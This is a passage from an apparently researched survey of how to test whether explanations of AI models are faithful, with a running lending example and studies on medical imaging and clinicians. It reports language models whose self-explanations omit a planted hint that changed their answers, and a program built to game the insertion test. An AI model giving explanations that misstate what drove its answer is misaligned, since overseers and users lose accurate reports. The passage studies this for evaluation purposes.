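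Rankings from the insertion test were more stable, but this did not show that the test was good. The test begins with an image of pure filler, unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were still far from normal. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data. None of the usual fillers both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the classifier confidently named an object even when the image contained only filler.

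*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem with removing words from text. Two reviews might be identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". A classifier labels the first positive and the second negative, and the explanation for each label is the last word. Without that word, the two reviews are the same text, so the classifier must give them the same label. One of the explanations will fail the test, although both may be correct.

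### Checking that a counterfactual flips the output

Ge and colleagues prefer to change the important features rather than remove them. Their method searches for new values of those features that would change the output. Validity is the share of inputs for which it finds them:

validity = (1/N) × Σ [f(xᵢ′) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ′ is the changed version of input xᵢ. They divide validity by the average size of the change, which they call proximity, so an explanation scores higher if small changes to its features are enough.

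The same check works for explanations that are already counterfactuals. According to explanation D, the applicant would need an income of 60,000 with her present record, and one run of the model confirms this. "An income of 200,000 would have got you the loan" is also valid, which is why the size of the change matters. "A clean record and an address outside region R would have got you the loan" is valid too, although the address alone would have been enough. To find such unnecessary changes, the tester can undo each part of the change in turn and see whether the model rejects the application again.

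Even a small, valid change may leave out what mattered most to the model, as Explanation D leaves out the address. A counterfactual can also look better while being less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models edited a text so that their own answer would change. When prompted to pick out evidence in the text first, the models made smaller, more human-like edits, but these edits reflected the models' behaviour less faithfully.

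### Planting the right answer

For most trained models, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, but researchers can build test cases in which they do. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, placed geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so a correct heatmap would highlight only the shape. Ordinary photographs of birds would not work for this test, because a classifier may recognise a bird partly from its usual surroundings.

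The planted answer has to be true of the model as well as the data. Suppose someone invents repayment records in which only missed payments cause default, but most people who miss payments live in region R. A model trained on those records might penalise people for living in region R. Explanation A would then match the rule used to create the data but still be false of the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes this distinction and tests explanations only against the features that influence the model.

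Researchers disagree about how much synthetic data can establish. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, accepts synthetic data as a test of fidelity if the data are generated so that only one rationale is possible. Comparison with human annotations tests only plausibility. *XAI-Units* (2025) is stricter and pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, because several models can fit the same data using different rules. This makes the right answer certain, but handcrafted models are much simpler than most models that need explaining. A method that passes may therefore still fail on a large neural network, though one that fails on handcrafted models is probably unreliable.

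### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight common tests in the same mathematical form to find out why their results differ. Some check whether an attribution predicts changes in the model's score, some whether changing the listed features changes the score, and others whether those features are enough to keep it high. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a test of predicted score changes can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. On this view, no test is correct in general because each checks a different claim, so the tester has to decide which claim matters to the person using the explanation.

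Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons given in credit refusal notices. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the refused applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's among the factors that contribute to it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

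| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

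Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not always better. If either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give both a zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking a lender should use. They argue that the approved applicant in the comparison should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to tell people where they fell short.

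Some tests are also too easy for certain methods. A common test checks whether an attribution adds up to the change in the model's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods pass it by design. The lender's attribution of +8, −3 and −4 adds up to the applicant's score of 1, but so would an attribution of +1 for income and 0 for the other two features.

The same disagreement occurs with prose explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked language models' explanations of their own answers by two published measures of faithfulness. The measures often disagreed, so the choice between them affected which explanations ranked highest. A developer who reports only one measure should therefore explain why it suits the purpose, and ideally choose it before seeing the results.

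### The right output by the wrong route

An explanation can score well on an output test by producing the same output as the model in a different way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with a program that searches directly for the pixel ranking with the best insertion score. The program beat the established attribution methods on every image classifier they tried, but its heatmaps were scattered and noisy. The same search could also make a classifier give the desired answer for an entirely black image.

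For each photograph, they then switched off the classifier's internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered most, until its confidence had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The rankings kept about 80 per cent of their score, though they should have lost much of it if they worked through the original computation. Most of their success therefore came from parts of the network that had mattered little to the original answer.

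This program was built to exploit the test, so the result does not mean that ordinary heatmaps have the same fault. It does suggest that tuning an explanation method on insertion scores is risky. Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking changes that moved the network's internal activity away from its activity on the original photograph, though this lowered the insertion score.

Looking inside a model does not guarantee a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a language model's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature being edited and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's outputs included an explicit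 statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change it. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained an unusual behaviour into a model and the tools could detect it as out of place.

### Testing self-explanations

A self-explanation is prose, so someone has to work out what it predicts. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that avoids most of this work by checking only whether the explanation mentions a particular detail. The tester inserts the detail into the prompt and reruns the model. The explanation should mention the detail if the answer changed and omit it otherwise. The score is the correlation, over many prompts, between the explanation mentioning the detail and the answer changing, so a model cannot score well by mentioning everything. But the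 test covers only the inserted details, so an explanation could pass while being wrong about the rest of the prompt.

Mayne and colleagues tested whole explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description from one of seven datasets, for example of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave. It then answered a question with two possible answers and explained its answer. Five other language models predicted what it would answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

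The predictors were often right without any explanation, which left little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured the gain as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the normalised gain would be 6/20, or 30 per cent.

Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. The average normalised gain was 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, and explanations did not help for some combinations of model and dataset. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, which means that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. For the largest models, the share of highly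 misleading explanations was still about 6 to 8 per cent.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer consistently. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 78 per cent. The explanations achieved 36 per cent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

These gains do not necessarily come from self-knowledge. An explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease also contains general medical reasoning, which would help to predict the answers of any competent model. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 per cent with their own explanations to 31.7 per cent with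 other models'. About nine tenths of the gain therefore required no special knowledge of the model being explained.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini a smaller model's answer to one question about a passage and asked it to predict the smaller model's answer to another. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-5-mini's accuracy changed when it also saw an explanation of the first answer.

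| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most important sentence, by attribution | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word, by attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and those of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Fluent rewriting helped little, although readers might well have preferred it to a sentence copied from the passage.

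Mayne and colleagues attribute the small remaining advantage of self-explanations to privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer cannot. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of privileged access. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. Privileged access, if it is real, would only give a model some information about how it tends to answer. The model's explanation could still misdescribe the computation behind a particular answer, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 did.

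### Sensitivity to wording

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, for three main reasons. Language models can give different answers and explanations on different runs. They can also react to changes that should not matter, such as a missing comma, so a changed answer may not be due to the feature the tester meant to change. And when a tester removes words, a model may rely on what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the text is odd. Some models still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word is removed.

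Testers can address the first objection with repeated runs, which Karvonen and colleagues used. The third applies mainly to tests that delete words, and much less to the real records in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The second is harder to answer. Suppose the lender used a language model, and deleting the line about a missed payment cut the refusal rate from 90 to 50 per cent. This drop would be weaker evidence for Explanation A if just reordering the lines of the application cut the rate to 55 per cent, because most of the drop could then be due to wording. A tester should therefore also run some harmless rewordings, and count only effects clearly larger than theirs as support for the explanation.

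Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions with different versions of their prompts, so their average result is unlikely to depend on one choice of words. Any individual explanation could still depend on how the prompt was worded.

The explanations can also change with the wording. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) asked language models to report on their own state while they worked on a task, and gave them tools that had no bearing on the task. The reports changed with the context, although the situation they described had not. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared self-explanations under different prompting styles, in a task where models decide whether two records describe the same thing. The faithfulness of the explanations depended strongly on the dataset and the model. A good result for one model and prompt is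 therefore weak evidence about other models and prompts.

### Agents that test their explanations first

Most of these tests take place after someone has written the explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX that runs them before the user sees anything. A language model, acting as an agent, drafts an explanation of another model using tools such as SHAP. It then checks the draft:

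1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the other model's behaviour.
2. It marks the claims that rest on unreliable tools or on its own general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict the claim.
4. It runs the other model on changed inputs and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

The agent keeps corroborated claims in the final explanation, drops or rewrites refuted ones, and either omits inconclusive ones or presents them as uncertain. When explaining the lender's model, for example, it would remove Explanation A from its draft.

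*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a system that also splits its explanations into claims, but checks them against the analysis they came from instead of running the model again. This can catch prose that misreports an attribution, but not errors in how the attribution itself describes the model.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools. They trained three models to play it: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of these models may do the same thing in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain their choices. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions about what the game-playing model would do if the situation changed, and the researchers ran the game-playing model to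 see which came true.

| Method | Share of predictions that came true |
|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw results from explanation tools | 0.20 |
| Agent without verification | 0.17 |
| Agent that reconsiders its draft without running tests | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

Asking the agent to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from rewriting alone. Yet ratings of fluency and relevance, also from a language model, were close to perfect with and without verification, so a reader would have had little chance of noticing which explanations the agent had tested.

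Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. The score may also be biased towards FAX, because the evaluation edits the game's situation with the same tool that the agent uses to check its claims. The predictions used to test each explanation came from its own claims, so an explanation that made a few simple claims could get easier tests. No people took part in the evaluation. Verification increased the text the language model had to process from about 15,000 to 39,000 tokens (pieces of words) per question.

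On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX at first scored 0.70, while a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74. The language model had probably learned which facts usually matter in such cases, and the models being explained had learned to use the same ones. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. FAX scored 0.71 on the new models, while the unaided language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Its original score had partly measured knowledge of the subject, as with the reasoning that transferred between models.

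Changing one feature at a time can also lead an agent to reject a true claim. Consider another applicant in region R with one missed payment, but an income of only 30,000. She scores 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. She would score 2 with a clean record, or 3 with an address outside the region, so the lender would still refuse her in either case. An agent that tested each claim separately might conclude that neither the missed payment nor the region contributed to the refusal. But with both changes she would score 6 and get the loan, which the agent would discover only by testing them together.

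## What domain knowledge adds, and what experts miss

If an agent tests the missed payment and region R separately, and so rules out both, it has run the model correctly but chosen its tests badly. A credit analyst, who often sees applicants with several problems on file, might have tested the two together. Cases like this suggest that checking whether an explanation agrees with a model requires knowledge of the model's field.

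Some explanations can be checked without domain knowledge. Anyone who can type a zero into the lender's form can show that Explanation A (she missed a payment) is false. The same is true of some tests of medical models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then repeated the questions with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A reader who knows no medicine can see that many of these explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

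Both examples refute an explanation, which a single well-chosen change can do. Supporting an explanation is harder because the tester has to know where to look for errors and what its words mean in the field.

### What an expert supplies

A tester who knows little about lending might run all her checks at an income of 50,000, where Explanation A and Explanation B (the address is in region R) tie at 75 per cent agreement. She would miss B's lead at 40,000, where it scores 100 per cent and A scores 50. Suppose a credit analyst knows that 70 per cent of the relevant applicants earn about 40,000 and the rest about 50,000. If the four combinations are equally common at each income, the agreement scores become

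A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 57.5 per cent

B: 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 92.5 per cent

The lender's records could supply the same proportions, so the analyst mainly saves time here. Expert judgment is harder to replace when records can't show whether a test input could occur. Researchers who edit medical images have this problem, and some ask specialists to review the edited images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), ophthalmologists judged whether altered pictures of the retina looked realistic. In *RoentMod* (2025), radiologists did the same for edited chest X-rays, which the researchers used to look for faults in diagnostic models.

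*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a model does not need realistic images. Realistic edits usually come from a generative model, which is also opaque, so it is hard to tell whether that model or the classifier is responsible for a given change. The paper's method starts with a scan that the classifier called healthy and moves the pixels in a small patch towards values that the classifier relied on in a diseased scan, until its answer changes. If a smudge that no doctor would call a tumour is enough to change the answer, the audit has found a fault in the classifier.

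This is a good argument about classifiers, but a weaker one about explanations. A doctor reads an explanation as a statement about patients, and the explanation might still be accurate for every real scan even if a strange smudge can fool the classifier. The method can also use an expert's knowledge, since a clinician can choose which part of the scan it alters.

Some explanations use words whose meaning depends on the field. Suppose a classifier diagnoses melanoma, and the explanation is that the mole has an irregular border. To test this, someone has to smooth the border in the photograph, change nothing else and run the classifier again. A programmer may not know whether a blurred edge counts as irregular, or whether her smoothing has also removed uneven colour at the rim, which dermatologists treat as a separate sign. If she guesses wrong, she will test a different claim from the one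 in the explanation. Many of the misleading explanations in the dermatology trials also came from loose use of such criteria.

Experts know, too, what tends to accompany a feature. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, collects several cases in which a medical classifier had learned to use something other than the disease:

- Systems for detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after they have found the condition.
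- A skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe relied partly on the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin.
- A pneumonia detector inferred which hospital an X-ray came from, using the markers that show the left or right side of the body.

A system that looks for drains will do well on old X-rays but may miss collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet. A heatmap over the affected side of the chest could look right to a programmer, while a radiologist would know to ask whether the model was relying on the drain. Other hidden factors don't appear as objects in the image. *RoentMod* gives the example that patients X-rayed lying on their backs tend to be sicker, so a model can learn to treat the view as a sign of disease.

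Once somebody suspects that a model relies on the X-ray view, running the model on altered images can show whether it does. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, trained on data that linked the condition to the view at ten different strengths. The researchers then changed the view in the test images. As the link grew stronger, performance on the altered images fell towards chance, while performance on the originals declined more gradually. Accuracy on the original images alone would have hidden much of the problem. But the researchers knew what to change because they had planted the link themselves. *Mask of Truth* (2025) points out that methods for finding such biases often depend on someone knowing about the bias beforehand.

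An agreement score counts every mismatch equally, although some do more harm than others. In the eight cases at incomes of 40,000 and 50,000, Explanation B's only error is to predict a refusal for someone in region R with a clean record and an income of 50,000, whom the lender would approve. Someone in that position who believed B might never apply and so miss out on a loan she could have had. One of Explanation A's errors would encourage someone with an income of 40,000 to apply and be refused. A credit adviser can judge which error is worse for a borrower. In medicine the difference in harm may be much larger, because an explanation that is wrong about when a classifier overlooks melanomas is more dangerous than one that is wrong about when it raises false alarms.

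### Physicians who read altered images

In some audits, experts also look at how an edited image differs from the original and say what the model is responding to. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports a study with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. They reviewed 240 X-rays that a classifier had flagged for one of six conditions, half of them wrongly. They saw each X-ray twice, once with three attribution maps and once with a short looping video in which software gradually removed the features behind the classifier's finding. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the classifier was right.

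The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device that doctors implant under the skin to give drugs, for a mass. The videos made this error plain by showing the port shrinking. One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. The earlier cases make this plausible, but the study reports no test of it, such as rerunning the classifier on X-rays with the tube edited out.

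These discoveries had little effect on the ratings. Compared with the attribution maps, the videos raised confidence in correct findings by 0.15 points. Confidence in false alarms should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The results were better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct findings and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. So an expert may learn something true about a model from altered images but still struggle to tell which of its diagnoses are wrong.

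A much larger audit covered five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles that resemble them. Two came from smartphone apps. The work appeared in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and DeGrave describes it in detail. The audit went as follows:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained software to alter a photograph until the classifier's answer changed, which gave a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same mole.
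2. They discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws.
3. Two dermatologists independently compared the remaining pairs, blind and in random order, and wrote down how the two versions differed.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference occurred and which version showed more of it.

A program could list the thousands of pixels that differ between two versions of a photograph, but the dermatologists described those differences as attributes that doctors can discuss. For all five classifiers, the most frequent difference was how dark the mole was. The classifiers usually rated darker moles as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. Several classifiers also reacted to brown spots or hair on the surrounding skin, or to how pink that skin was, and the same attribute sometimes shifted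 their predictions in opposite directions.

The researchers then tested the effect of pinkness by running the classifiers on 20,260 photographs with shifted colours. Pinker pictures made a classifier called DeepDerm lean towards benign and one called Scanoma lean towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. A programmer who took "pinker" to mean inflamed skin would have made the wrong edit, because the dermatologists had distinguished it from erythema, or redness of the skin itself. The pinkness often covered the whole picture evenly, as a tint from lighting or camera settings would.

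Most of the other attributes did not get this second check. The researchers had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment pattern, for example, without altering something else. They did change the brightness of the pictures, because one classifier in particular seemed to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of cancer. The results varied with the method, so they could not tell whether that classifier was reacting to poor lighting or to the patient's skin tone.

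The dermatologists typically agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect but differed in how often they noticed it. They could only name what they could see and had words for, and classifiers can use other signals. Some can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. A wider panel might notice more. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method at Google in which experts from several disciplines interpret the visual cues.

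### The argument for keeping experts out

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people judge plausibility. They also reject tests that compare explanations with answers people have marked as correct. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and an expert's answers describe what the model should have done, which may differ from what it did.

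Evidence from medicine supports this view. An expert may mark down a true explanation, as the Pointing Game did with the altered digit model. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that correctly shows a classifier using patient information in the background of the image instead of the tumour. An expert may also approve a false explanation, which is harder to notice. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, and the tools that medical teachers use to grade reasoning were not designed to detect this.

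Afolabi and colleagues looked for such reasoning by asking the three language models to explain each answer step by step. They then took one step at a time, blanked out the part of the question it was based on, and ran the model again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. The other steps may still have played a part, because a question may contain several clues that are each enough for the diagnosis. Even so, a physician who only read the explanations could not have told which steps the answer depended on.

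The objection applies to an expert who reads an explanation and judges it faithful, but not to the dermatologists in DeGrave's audit. They described differences between pictures, and the classifiers' outputs determined which pictures they saw. Jacovi and Goldberg's own survey of methods includes forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output and their predictions are checked against the actual output. More recent medical research also involves interpreting explanations before testing them. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), which adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, splits a written explanation into separate claims for checking, including claims about how useful it would be to obtain a missing test result.

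Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that no explanation will match a complex model everywhere, since an explanation always leaves information out. They therefore ask for measures of when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Deciding what is sufficient for diagnosing melanoma requires knowing how the remaining errors would affect patients, so this part of their proposal needs domain judgement.

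### Doctors who saw a faithfulness score

If experts tend to mistake plausibility for faithfulness, one remedy would be to measure faithfulness by running the model and show them the result. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) studied how 22 doctors and 22 computer science students would use such a score. Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers, each 97 per cent accurate. For each classifier, they saw one picture with the supposedly important regions highlighted and an "F-score" between 0 and 1. The F-score is similar to the agreement score in the lender's test, but it uses slightly altered inputs and also counts near matches.

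Han and colleagues varied two things. The F-score was either very high or very low (0.95 or 0.05, for example), and the highlights covered either the part of the picture that an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. Participants saw all four combinations in each of three tasks:

- telling male from female monarch butterflies, after a short lesson for the students only;
- telling monarch butterflies from viceroys, after a lesson for both groups;
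- telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, with no lesson, so that only the doctors were experts.

They answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average answer in the X-ray task.

| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant highlights, high F-score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
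| Relevant instead of irrelevant highlights, low F-score | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| High instead of low F-score, relevant highlights | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High instead of low F-score, irrelevant highlights | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Only the doctors' two responses to the highlights were statistically significant. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014 (the paper misprints this as 0.0001). The doctors' gain of 0.82 from a high F-score narrowly missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0026, so the doctors may have given the score some weight when the highlights looked right.

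The response in the first row was reasonable, because a doctor should reject a model if a true explanation shows it relying on the wrong part of the chest. The response in the second row is more worrying. An explanation with an F-score of 0.05 contains almost no true information about the model, so well-placed highlights should not count in the model's favour, but the doctors still rated such models 1.11 points higher. One wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats".

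The butterfly tasks suggest that the doctors could use the F-score when they lacked knowledge of the subject, and that a few facts about butterfly wings were enough to make people neglect it. The doctors had received no lesson for the task on male and female monarchs. In that task, a high F-score raised their ratings by 0.45 points when the highlights were relevant and 0.80 points when they were irrelevant, though only the larger effect was significant. The students, who had just had the lesson, followed the highlights. In the task where both groups had a lesson, both followed the highlights and neither responded significantly to the score.

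Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four comparisons that could have shown it was significant, and it came from the doctors looking at butterflies. The students looking at X-rays did not respond significantly to either the score or the highlights.

The study was small, and the analysis left out participants whose own classifications did not fit their supposed level of expertise. The models were fictional, and the researchers drew the highlights by hand and assigned the scores. This let them separate the two factors cleanly but produced more extreme cases than a real audit would. Participants said whether they would recommend a model, but not whether they thought the explanation was true. The study therefore suggests that experts may disregard a faithfulness score, but it does not measure how often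 they would do so at work.

False explanations that make sense in the field are also easy to leave out of a test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians received deliberately faulty explanations of recommended insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions, and experts then made sure that none of the results matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. This kept the test fair to the clinicians, but it also removed the false explanations that an expert would be most likely to believe.

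### Clinicians who saw a biased model

Domain knowledge should help most when the explanation is accurate but the model is flawed. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received heatmaps.

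Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how that figure changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than without any AI.

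Clinicians can miss a model's bias even when a heatmap shows signs of it. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The highlights are outside the lungs, on the bones, whose density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To catch the error, they would have had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant. To understand the bias, they would also have had to infer that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, because a heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found.

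These clinicians made the opposite mistake to Han's doctors, who reacted strongly to badly placed highlights. The difference may be due to the task. Han's doctors were judging models and had little to look at except the highlights, while Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing patients and also had symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray to consider. If so, a hospital should set aside time to audit a model rather than count on doctors to discover its faults while treating patients.

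The format of an explanation can also affect how well physicians resist a wrong answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, all with scans, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The gains from the short answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not significant.

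The table below shows how often the radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases where the explanation was medically correct and the second is for cases where it was not.

| Format | Diagnosis right (per cent) | Diagnosis wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90, 81 | 25, 31 |
| List of five | 88, 75 | 63, 80 |
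| Step-by-step reasoning | 91, 94 | 30 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. It clearly did so compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may look complete and discourage a radiologist from thinking of a sixth. But it did not lead radiologists to reject more wrong diagnoses than the short answer did. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent with the short answer and 65 per cent with the first item on its list. A statistical adjustment for these differences still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The wrong diagnoses also came from very few cases, with only four in the step-by-step group.

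The radiologists seemed to pay little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they adopted it 91 per cent of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94 per cent if it was incorrect. If specialists overlook medical errors in an explanation when they accept its conclusion, they are unlikely to notice that a medically correct explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The radiologists also had no way to detect this in the experiment, since nobody reran GPT-4 on altered cases.

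### Who should do which part

The example of the mole with the supposedly irregular border shows how a team could divide the work. According to the explanation, the classifier diagnosed melanoma because of the border.

1. A dermatologist says what the phrase covers and which other features an edit must leave alone, such as colour.
2. Engineers smooth the border in this photograph and in others like it. They also make control images with small edits that should not matter.
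3. The dermatologist looks at the edited pictures before anyone runs the classifier. She rejects any that could not show a real mole or that differ in more than the border.
4. The engineers run the classifier on all the pictures and count how often its answer changes. The dermatologist's opinion of the explanation has no effect on this count.
5. She examines the cases that did not go as the explanation predicts and suggests other causes, such as surgical ink, which the engineers test with new edits.
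6. She decides whether the remaining mismatches could harm patients, and whether the border is a good enough reason for the diagnosis.

Step 3 comes before step 4 so that she cannot, even unintentionally, keep only the pictures that suit the explanation. For the lender's model, steps 1 to 3 take almost no expertise, because every feature is a labelled box on a form and anyone can change one box at a time. The expert has to do more of the work when the explanation's terms are further from the model's inputs, as when the explanation refers to an "irregular border" but the inputs are pixels.

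Without the runs, the dermatologist could not tell whether a classifier reacts to borders or to surgical ink, just as the applicant could not tell the two lenders apart. Engineers working without her could make a different mistake. If smoothing the border also erased the ink around it, the classifier's answer might change every time, and the engineers would report perfect agreement for a false explanation.

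## Running a review by domain experts

A lender that sends out thousands of explanations cannot have engineers and a credit analyst work through each one together. It can have a few analysts review a sample, in six steps:

1. Choose experts who do the same task as the model.
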